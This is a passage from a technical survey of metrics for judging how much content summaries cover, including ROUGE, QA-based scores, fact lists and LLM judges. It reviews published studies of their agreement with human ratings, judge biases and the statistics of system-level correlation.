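A completeness rating of 0.71 corresponded to coverage of 6 percent of the facts, so such a rating can't be read as a percentage of content. But apart from ties, the ratings ranked all eight models in the same order as the fact counts did, both here and on a second dataset of screenshots. The very narrow range that the researchers criticize was in the ratings for hallucination and readability.

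Their preferred score separates the models more, but it doesn't measure coverage. It multiplies the share of main facts that a summary includes by one minus the share of supporting facts, so a summary that includes every fact scores zero. The wider separation also doesn't show that the score is accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need to compare their scores with people's preferences.

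A rating can also contain an error that a list would make visible. When five models had to summarize groups of related documents in 100 words, the judge's hallucination scores fell from nearly 10 out of 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. Fahimi and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge treating omitted details as invented ones.

### Preference for machine-written summaries

Fang and colleagues gave their judges an even looser task. They showed each judge an article and two summaries, one human and one generated, and asked it only to name the better one. The nine judges were three sizes of Gemma 3, two Llama 3 models, Phi-4 mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini. All had roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters except GPT-4o mini, whose size isn't public. The judges made more than 94,000 decisions about 6,744 generated summaries of CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum articles.

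Each judge saw every pair of summaries in both orders. If it picked the same summary both times, that counted as a choice, and any other result counted as a tie. The researchers measured overlap between the two summaries by averaging ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and two versions of BLEU.

Eight of the nine judges chose the generated summary more often as overlap fell; the exception was the smallest, Gemma 3 1B. Mistral, for example, chose the generated summary less than 25 percent of the time when average overlap was above 0.5. At high overlap, the judges mostly produced ties, in which the larger models tended to pick the summary that came last and the smaller models the one that came first.

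Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because two summaries with high overlap are nearly the same text and give little reason to prefer one over the other. To get enough high-overlap pairs, the researchers also had models rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases, so many of the "generated" summaries in those pairs were lightly edited human ones. The more informative result is that the human summary hardly ever won, even when the two summaries were very different.

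It is harder to say whether that is a mistake, because the study had no human ratings of the same pairs, and people have also preferred machine summaries to website highlights. The prompt didn't mention coverage, so a judge could have chosen on style alone. The results do show that such a verdict can't be used as evidence that the generated summary covers more.

### Inconsistent ratings

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as raters of the SummEval summaries. When GPT-4 rated the same summaries several times, its ratings agreed with each other less (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59) than the ratings of different human experts did (0.66). On a scale of 1 to 100, the models gave scores of 90 and 95 very often and almost never gave one below 60.

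Asking for several ratings at once caused a bigger problem. When GPT-4 scored coherence and factual consistency in the same answer, the two scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the human scores. A coverage rating that follows a fluency rating in the same answer may therefore mostly repeat the fluency rating. Asking for each rating in a separate prompt avoids this problem.

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?*, Donati, Savino and Torroni gave 24 models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, detailed instructions for rating 50 summaries of Italian news on five criteria. Most models gave higher scores than the human expert. Their rank correlations with the expert ranged from −0.18 to 0.28, although the abstract reports 0.6 to 0.7 for criteria such as relevance. The study used one expert and ten articles,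 which is too few to settle how well the models rate summaries.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour text from its own model, as BARTScore does. In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) found the same bias in similar metrics built on other language models. The bias was stronger when the metric and the summarizer also had the same size and fine-tuning.

Giving the judge a list of yes-or-no questions doesn't remove its bias toward its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a test. Among outputs that failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50 percent more likely to pass their own than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so when judging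 code. However, its verdicts were right 97 percent of the time, so the ratio describes how a small number of errors were split between its own outputs and those of other models.

Pombal and colleagues found about as much self-preference when judges used lists as when they gave ratings, and much less than when they picked the better of two outputs. A majority vote among five models from different companies reduced it further. They didn't test summaries, where deciding whether "thousands" covers "12,000" gives a judge more room to be lenient than counting commas does.

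Some reported self-preference may be ordinary confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge which got a hard question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. They compared how often a judge voted for its own inferior answer with how often it voted for another model's equally inferior answer. About half of the earlier results, from a set of experiments that included news summaries, were no longer statistically significant. The other half were, so a judge from a different company than the summarizer is still the safer choice. Fahimi and colleagues' contract results show why this matters: GPT-4.1 listed the facts and judged the summaries, and its smaller sibling GPT-4.1 mini came first. (GPT-4o, from the same company, came last, so a general bias towards OpenAI's models can't be the whole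 explanation.)

### Cost, repeatability and missing facts

ROUGE is still by far the cheapest of these methods, and it always gives the same score when run with the same software and settings.

| Method | Work for each candidate | Same score when repeated? | Identifies missing facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Counting words | Yes | No |
| QAEval | A model answers every question | Yes, with fixed models and settings | Partly, since correct answers in other words look missing |
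| A2CU | A model checks every statement | Yes, with fixed models and settings | Yes |
| A3CU | A small model reads both texts once | Yes, with fixed models and settings | No |
| LLM judge with a list | An LLM checks every item | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| LLM judge with one rating | An LLM reads the summary once | Not guaranteed | No |

Testing ten systems on all 8,652 question-answer pairs for QAPyramid's 500 references takes about 86,500 verdicts, whereas a judge that rates each summary once makes 5,000. A small off-the-shelf model can do the checking with less compute. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a version of DeBERTa had an F1 of 81.6, 3.4 points below GPT-4o.

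A fact list shows what a summary left out. ROUGE can print the reference words that have no match, but for the Eastfield summaries this would mix paraphrased words such as "shut" with real omissions such as "Thursday". A fact list would name the day of the shutdown, the number of homes and the repair date. Anyone who disagrees with the verdict on "thousands" can change that one item and recalculate the score.

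Saved verdicts also help with repeatability. If a company updates or withdraws the model used as a judge, nobody can rerun the evaluation exactly. But if the researchers have published the facts, the prompt and each yes-or-no verdict, other people can still check the old verdicts by hand and run a new judge on the same facts.

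## How well the scores agree with human judgments of coverage

Having people judge whether a summary covers each fact takes a lot of work, but one set of their judgments can be used to test every automatic score. In published tests, agreement between the scores and human judgments ranges from almost perfect to none, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

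### Lin's tests on the DUC data

Lin tested ROUGE in 2004 on summaries from DUC 2001 to 2003 that already had DUC coverage scores. He averaged each system's ROUGE scores and its coverage scores, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two averages across the 6 to 18 systems in each task. The table gives his results for 100-word summaries, using one reference and without stemming or removing stop words.

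| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| One article, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Several articles, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Several articles, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Several articles, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The 0.99 correlation for summaries of single articles in 2002 is nearly perfect. The 2001 correlations for summaries of several articles are much weaker. With 14 systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 95 percent level. ROUGE-2 is barely above that threshold, and ROUGE-1 doesn't reach it.

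Stop words accounted for much of ROUGE-1's weak correlation with human judgments on that task. When Lin removed them, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.86. On single articles from the same year, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.84, and ROUGE-2's correlation fell by 0.01.

Whether ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 agreed better with human judgments also depended on the task. For summaries of about ten words, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.75 for ROUGE-2. Some of those summaries were keywords or headline-like phrases, and a list of keywords can cover the right content without sharing many word pairs with a reference summary.

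### Why averages agree better

Lin suggests that the results for several articles were weaker because the judges had scored only about 30 summaries per system. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that systems differ in true coverage with variance $V$, and that human scores and ROUGE both reflect those differences fully. Each also adds its own unrelated error, with variance $E$, to every summary. Averaging over $n$ summaries divides the error variance by $n$, so the correlation between the two sets of averages is

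$$r_n=\frac{V}{V+E/n}$$

If the error variance is nine times the variance between systems, the correlation is only 0.10 with one summary per system. Averaging over 29 summaries per system raises it to 0.76, over 149 to 0.94 and over 295 to 0.97. A metric can therefore have a high correlation on system averages even if it gives almost no information about a single summary.

In the model, if the systems are more alike, so that $V$ is a tenth as large, the correlation for averages over 149 summaries falls from 0.94 to 0.62, even though the metric makes the same errors.

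Averaging won't remove an error that affects all of a system's summaries, such as the ROUGE points a system loses by always rewording.

In Lin's results, ROUGE-2 agreed more closely with human judges on longer summaries. The judges in DUC 2001 scored 29 summaries per system at each of four lengths. With several references, ROUGE-2's correlation with their scores was 0.43 for 50-word summaries, 0.59 for 100 words, 0.84 for 200 and 0.88 for 400. A longer summary gives ROUGE more words to match and the judge more content to assess, so chance probably has less influence on both scores. These results give some support for using ROUGE-2 on long summaries, but not on the short ones that most news datasets contain.

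### Agreement on single summaries

Most people who look up a ROUGE score for one summary have no other scores to average it with. The best evidence for that use comes from Deutsch and Roth, who found that ROUGE-1 and BERTScore each had a correlation of 0.59 with pyramid scores on TAC 2008, while ROUGE-2 had 0.58. Squaring 0.59 gives 0.35, so a linear prediction from ROUGE-1 would account for roughly a third of the variation in pyramid scores.

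No other metric did much better. METEOR and S3 tied for the highest of the dozen at 0.63, but S3 was trained on human pyramid scores. PyrEval, which is designed to automate the pyramid method, reached only 0.35, perhaps because it often fails to recognize content units.

*Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) reports Kendall coefficients for TAC 2008 and 2009 together. ROUGE-2 had a coefficient of 0.45 with pyramid scores, so it put about 73 percent of pairs of summaries in the same order as the annotators did, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The older version of ROUGE that compares words by their vectors did slightly worse, at 0.43.

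Peyrard's 0.45 looks lower than Deutsch and Roth's 0.58, but it isn't evidence of weaker agreement, because Kendall's coefficient usually comes out lower than Pearson's on the same data. For two scores with a joint normal distribution, the relation is

$$\tau=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r)$$

so a Pearson correlation of 0.58 corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.39. *AllSummedUp* (2025), a comparison of summarization metrics, complains that some studies report Kendall, others Pearson and newer ones Spearman (another rank correlation), which makes it hard to compare their figures. A reader who sees 0.6 in one paper and 0.4 in another should check the coefficient before deciding that one metric is better.

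### Neural systems on CNN/DailyMail

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from the mostly extractive DUC and TAC systems still held for neural summarizers. They collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 11 extractive and 14 abstractive systems. They split each reference summary into short facts, about 10.5 on average, and four crowd workers marked which of these facts each system's summary contained. After the researchers dropped the worker who most often disagreed with the others on each article, agreement among the rest (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.66. The resulting dataset, REALSumm, measures quite directly how much of the reference a summary covers.

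One example concerns a football match. The reference has 13 facts, including that Bayern Munich beat Porto 6–1 on Tuesday, that the team reached the semi-finals and that Thomas Müller led the celebrations with a megaphone. Workers found seven of the 13 in a summary by BART, so its coverage is 0.54. Counting the words without stemming gives a ROUGE-1 recall of 24/57, or 0.42. The workers accepted "highest scoring German" as stating that Müller was the leading German scorer, but ROUGE matched only "German". ROUGE also counted "with" and "supporters" from a sentence about the celebrations as matches, although the workers marked both of the reference's facts about the celebrations as missing.

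Overall, ROUGE agreed with human scores better than the newer metrics did in this test. Bhandari and colleagues used the recall version of each metric where one existed, since their human scores are a form of recall. At system level, ROUGE-2 had a significantly higher correlation with human scores than every other metric, for the abstractive systems and for all 25 systems together. For the extractive systems, no metric was significantly better than the rest. The ROUGE metrics also correlated best with human scores for individual summaries.

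MoverScore was one of the two best metrics on the TAC data, but its later results show that such rankings transfer poorly to other data. For the extractive systems, its correlation with human judgments was 0.74 on single summaries but only 0.05 on system averages.

That reverses the usual pattern. The simple model above can't produce this result because it treats all variation within a system as error. A likely explanation is that some extracts of an article include the key sentence and others don't, a difference that both people and the metric can detect. Over 100 articles, all the extractors find the key sentence about equally often, so their average scores are close and small consistent biases in the metric can determine their order.

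As the researchers narrowed the comparison to fewer top systems of both types, every metric's correlation with human scores also fell, and some became negative. Among abstractive systems alone, ROUGE-2's correlation stayed high. There were too few systems for significance tests, but the pattern makes sense. Systems that copy and systems that rewrite differ in wording for reasons unrelated to coverage, and good systems differ less in coverage, so the wording has more effect on how their scores compare.

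In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) compared the scores with a different human judgment, expert ratings of relevance, which is judged against the source article. The experts rated summaries by 16 neural systems. With 11 references per article, the system-level Kendall correlations with relevance were 0.41 for ROUGE-1, 0.29 for ROUGE-2 and 0.43 for BERTScore F1. CHRF, an old translation metric that counts shared runs of characters, had the highest correlation, at 0.59.

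ROUGE-2 agreed much better with the experts' ratings of factual consistency, with a coefficient of 0.59, than with their ratings of relevance. A wrong name or number lowers ROUGE-2 very little, so its agreement with the consistency ratings may come from copying rather than from detecting false statements. Some of these systems copied long passages from the article, and the average length of the copied passages had a coefficient of 0.65 with consistency. Copying keeps a summary accurate and may also raise the number of word pairs it shares with the references.

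### Half a point of ROUGE

Tests like these usually include systems of very different quality, but researchers normally compare a new system with the best earlier one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed papers for *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They then checked whether ROUGE scores agree with human judgments for systems this close.

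Across all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.45 with the SummEval relevance ratings and 0.73 with the REALSumm coverage scores. For pairs less than half a point apart, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.0. About a fifth of SummEval's 120 pairs were that close, so a correlation of 0.08 means ROUGE-1 ordered roughly 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly.

BERTScore has the same weakness to a lesser degree. On SummEval, its coefficient was 0.77 for all pairs and 0.42 for the closest fifth. (Fabbri and colleagues' 0.43 for all systems came from the same ratings, but with more references and ROUGE-style averages over only the 100 judged articles, which is a reminder of how much these figures depend on the set-up.)

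Unreliable human rankings partly explain the results on close pairs. Deutsch and colleagues estimated that two human rankings of the same systems, each based on a different random sample of 100 articles, would have a correlation coefficient of only about 0.8 to 0.85. The rankings would presumably disagree mostly about nearly equal systems, and on those even a perfect metric would often seem wrong. Deutsch and colleagues also say that their data may be too limited for a firm conclusion. Their result therefore doesn't prove that a half-point lead is meaningless, but nobody has good evidence that such a lead means more coverage.

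Metric scores are easier to estimate precisely than human scores, because software can score summaries of all 11,490 articles in the CNN/DailyMail test set, while human judges can read only a small sample. When Deutsch and colleagues used the full test set, the variance of the metrics' averages fell by about 99 percent. The confidence intervals for the correlations became 51 percent narrower on SummEval and 16 percent narrower on REALSumm. With the judged articles only, ROUGE-2's interval on SummEval had run from −0.09 to 0.84.

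RoSE shows the same drop for similar systems, based on more human judgments. Liu and colleagues sorted the 66 pairs of CNN/DailyMail systems into six groups of 11, from the smallest difference in ACU score to the largest. ROUGE-1 recall ordered six of the 11 pairs correctly in the closest group, nine in the next group, and all 11 in each of the other four. ROUGE-2 and BERTScore each ordered five pairs correctly in the closest group.

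Human evaluations need many articles to detect small differences between systems. By one calculation, an evaluation with 100 articles has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference only when the systems are more than 5 points apart on ROUGE-1 recall. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, the chance is about 20 percent with 100 articles and 50 percent with 500. Human evaluations in recent papers typically used 50 to 100 articles.

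Large gaps between systems' ROUGE scores are safer to rely on than small ones as a sign of different coverage, as long as the systems are of the same kind. GPT-3 and BRIO were not of the same kind in Goyal and colleagues' study.

### Do high-scoring summaries need a different test?

Peyrard raised a related worry about individual summaries. Most of the summaries that people scored for TAC are mediocre by later standards, so a metric that worked well on them might fail on good ones.

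Peyrard had no human ratings of high-scoring summaries, so he compared the metrics with each other. A program repeatedly recombined and altered summaries of the TAC articles to increase their score on one of five metrics, producing about 160,000 summaries. Peyrard kept those that beat LexRank, a standard extractive baseline, on at least one metric. The Kendall correlation between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 among the original TAC summaries but −0.19 among the high-scoring ones. The correlation between ROUGE-2 and the word-vector version of ROUGE fell from 0.64 to 0.02.

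If two metrics rank the same good summaries in unrelated orders, at least one of them must often be wrong. The experiment can't show which one, and reporting both metrics doesn't help much. Peyrard found that the better a summary was, the harder it was to find another that scored higher on all five metrics.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) and found that metrics rank summaries differently within any narrow range of scores, low or high, so high scores weren't the cause of the disagreement. Summaries within a narrow range may be so similar that they are hard to rank. Peyrard had rejected the width of the range as an explanation because his high-scoring summaries spanned 38 percent of the full range and the TAC summaries spanned 35 percent. His way of selecting summaries may also have contributed. He kept only those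 that beat the baseline on at least one metric, which removes the summaries that score low on everything and by itself makes the remaining scores agree less.

The dispute makes little practical difference to someone choosing between two good LLM summaries, because under either explanation ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L should often rank them differently.

### Fifty metrics on RoSE

Liu and colleagues tested 50 metrics and variants against RoSE's ACU scores. The table gives Kendall coefficients for some of them, using recall where a metric has a recall version. The data cover 12 systems for CNN/DailyMail and eight each for XSum and SAMSum.

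| Metric | CNN/DailyMail: systems | CNN/DailyMail: summaries | XSum: systems | XSum: summaries | SAMSum: systems | SAMSum: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| QAEval | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Lite³Pyramid | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
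| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

G-Eval prompts an LLM for a score, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to ask about recall. Lite³Pyramid automates a simplified pyramid method.

Among single summaries, ROUGE-1 has the highest coefficient in the table on both news datasets. It put about 73 percent of pairs in the right order on CNN/DailyMail, but only 65 percent on XSum. XSum's references average fewer than five facts, but so do SAMSum's, so the number of facts can't explain why XSum is harder. Liu and colleagues suspect that XSum's references have more complex structures.

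The LLM-based scores did no better than the traditional ones, although they had done well on SummEval. This finding is dated, because the models were the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they gave each summary a score instead of checking it against a list of facts. A2CU, which does check a list, agreed with the ACU scores of individual summaries better than ROUGE-1 did on all three datasets, though it was trained on RoSE's own annotations.

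Software can also do part of the work of writing content units and checking summaries against them. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) compared several such methods with 15 existing metrics. Lite²Pyramid, which uses human-written units and automates the checking, consistently had the highest correlations with pyramid scores for individual summaries. On TAC 2008 and 2009, replacing half of the human-written units with software-generated ones lowered the Pearson correlation by only 0.01.

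ROUGE-1 agreed with RoSE's ratings of how similar summaries were to the reference, but not with its ratings of how well they covered the article. The opposite was true of Lite³Pyramid and QAEval, whose system-level correlation coefficients were 0.67 and 0.52 for article coverage but −0.17 and −0.08 for similarity to the reference.

Lite³Pyramid and QAEval do not use the article, so neither can detect an important fact that the reference lacks. Length is a simpler explanation than source coverage for their agreement with people who rated summaries against the article. Both scores work like recall, so they favour longer summaries, as those raters did.

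### Papers, government reports and patents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from news. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 metrics and several LLM judges on seven datasets, five of which have human ratings of coverage or relevance. The abstract reports "weak or negative correlation with human judgments" for word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU, but that finding also covers accuracy and writing quality. The table gives only the Kendall coefficients for coverage or relevance, with asterisks marking statistical significance.

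| Metric | News (SummEval) | Reddit posts | Scientific papers | Government reports | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.29* | 0.49* | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.27 | 0.29* | 0.36 | 0.55* | 0.53 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.35* | 0.15 | −0.46* | 0.32 |
| Majority vote of three LLM judges | 0.76* | 0.33* | 0.53* | 0.00 | 0.95* |

ROUGE's coefficients for coverage are positive on all five datasets, though several are too uncertain to rule out zero. BLEU is the only word-overlap metric with negative coefficients for coverage. BERTScore has a significant negative coefficient on government reports, where it tended to give higher scores to the systems that people rated lower.

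The LLM judges agreed with human judgments of coverage far better than ROUGE did on news and had the highest coefficient on patents, but they were useless on government reports. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this failure to the length of the documents, which average more than 27,000 words. The judges were small open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, much less capable than current ones.

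That explanation has two problems. The scientific papers were just as long, and the same judges did reasonably well on them. The reported lengths are also doubtful. The paper gives an average of 343 words for the SummEval summaries, but systems trained on CNN/DailyMail usually write 55 to 80 words. The figures are probably character counts, in which case the government reports averaged fewer than 5,000 words.

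The ROUGE results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which text it compared the summaries with. It was probably the source, because the paper describes its approach as evaluation without references and attributes the high ROUGE scores of some patent summaries to their copying of long phrases. ROUGE-1's coefficient of 0.20 on SummEval also suggests this, since it is half of what Fabbri and colleagues found for the same quality with 11 references. If ROUGE did use the source, these figures measure how well copying predicts coverage, but ROUGE scores in most papers don't measure copying from the source.

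The human ratings for summaries of papers and government reports may not measure coverage either. According to Nguyen and colleagues, experts marked each sentence in a summary as relevant or not, and the summary's rating is the average. A summary with only one sentence would then get the highest rating if that sentence was relevant, however much it left out.

ROUGE-1's results are most encouraging on patents, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to patents' fixed terminology. But the evidence is limited. The dataset has summaries by only six models, and the reported coefficients are consistent with a calculation from five system averages. With so few averages, reversing the order of one pair changes the coefficient by 0.2, and even a coefficient of 0.8 isn't statistically significant.

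The paper focuses on LLM summaries, but most of its test summaries come from older systems. The SummEval summaries come from models dating from 2017 to 2019, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only general-purpose chat model among the six in the patent set. Current models reword more freely and make different mistakes, so ROUGE's agreement with human judgments could be higher or lower on their summaries.

Nguyen and colleagues advise organizations to collect human ratings of summaries in their own field, such as medicine or finance, and to check which metrics agree with those ratings before relying on any. To rate coverage, people should check each summary against a list of facts. A hospital could have clinicians list what a summary of a patient's record must contain and mark which items each model's summaries state. It could then check whether ROUGE ranks the models in the same order as the clinicians'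 marks do, and whether ROUGE gives low scores to individual summaries that omit a diagnosis or a drug.
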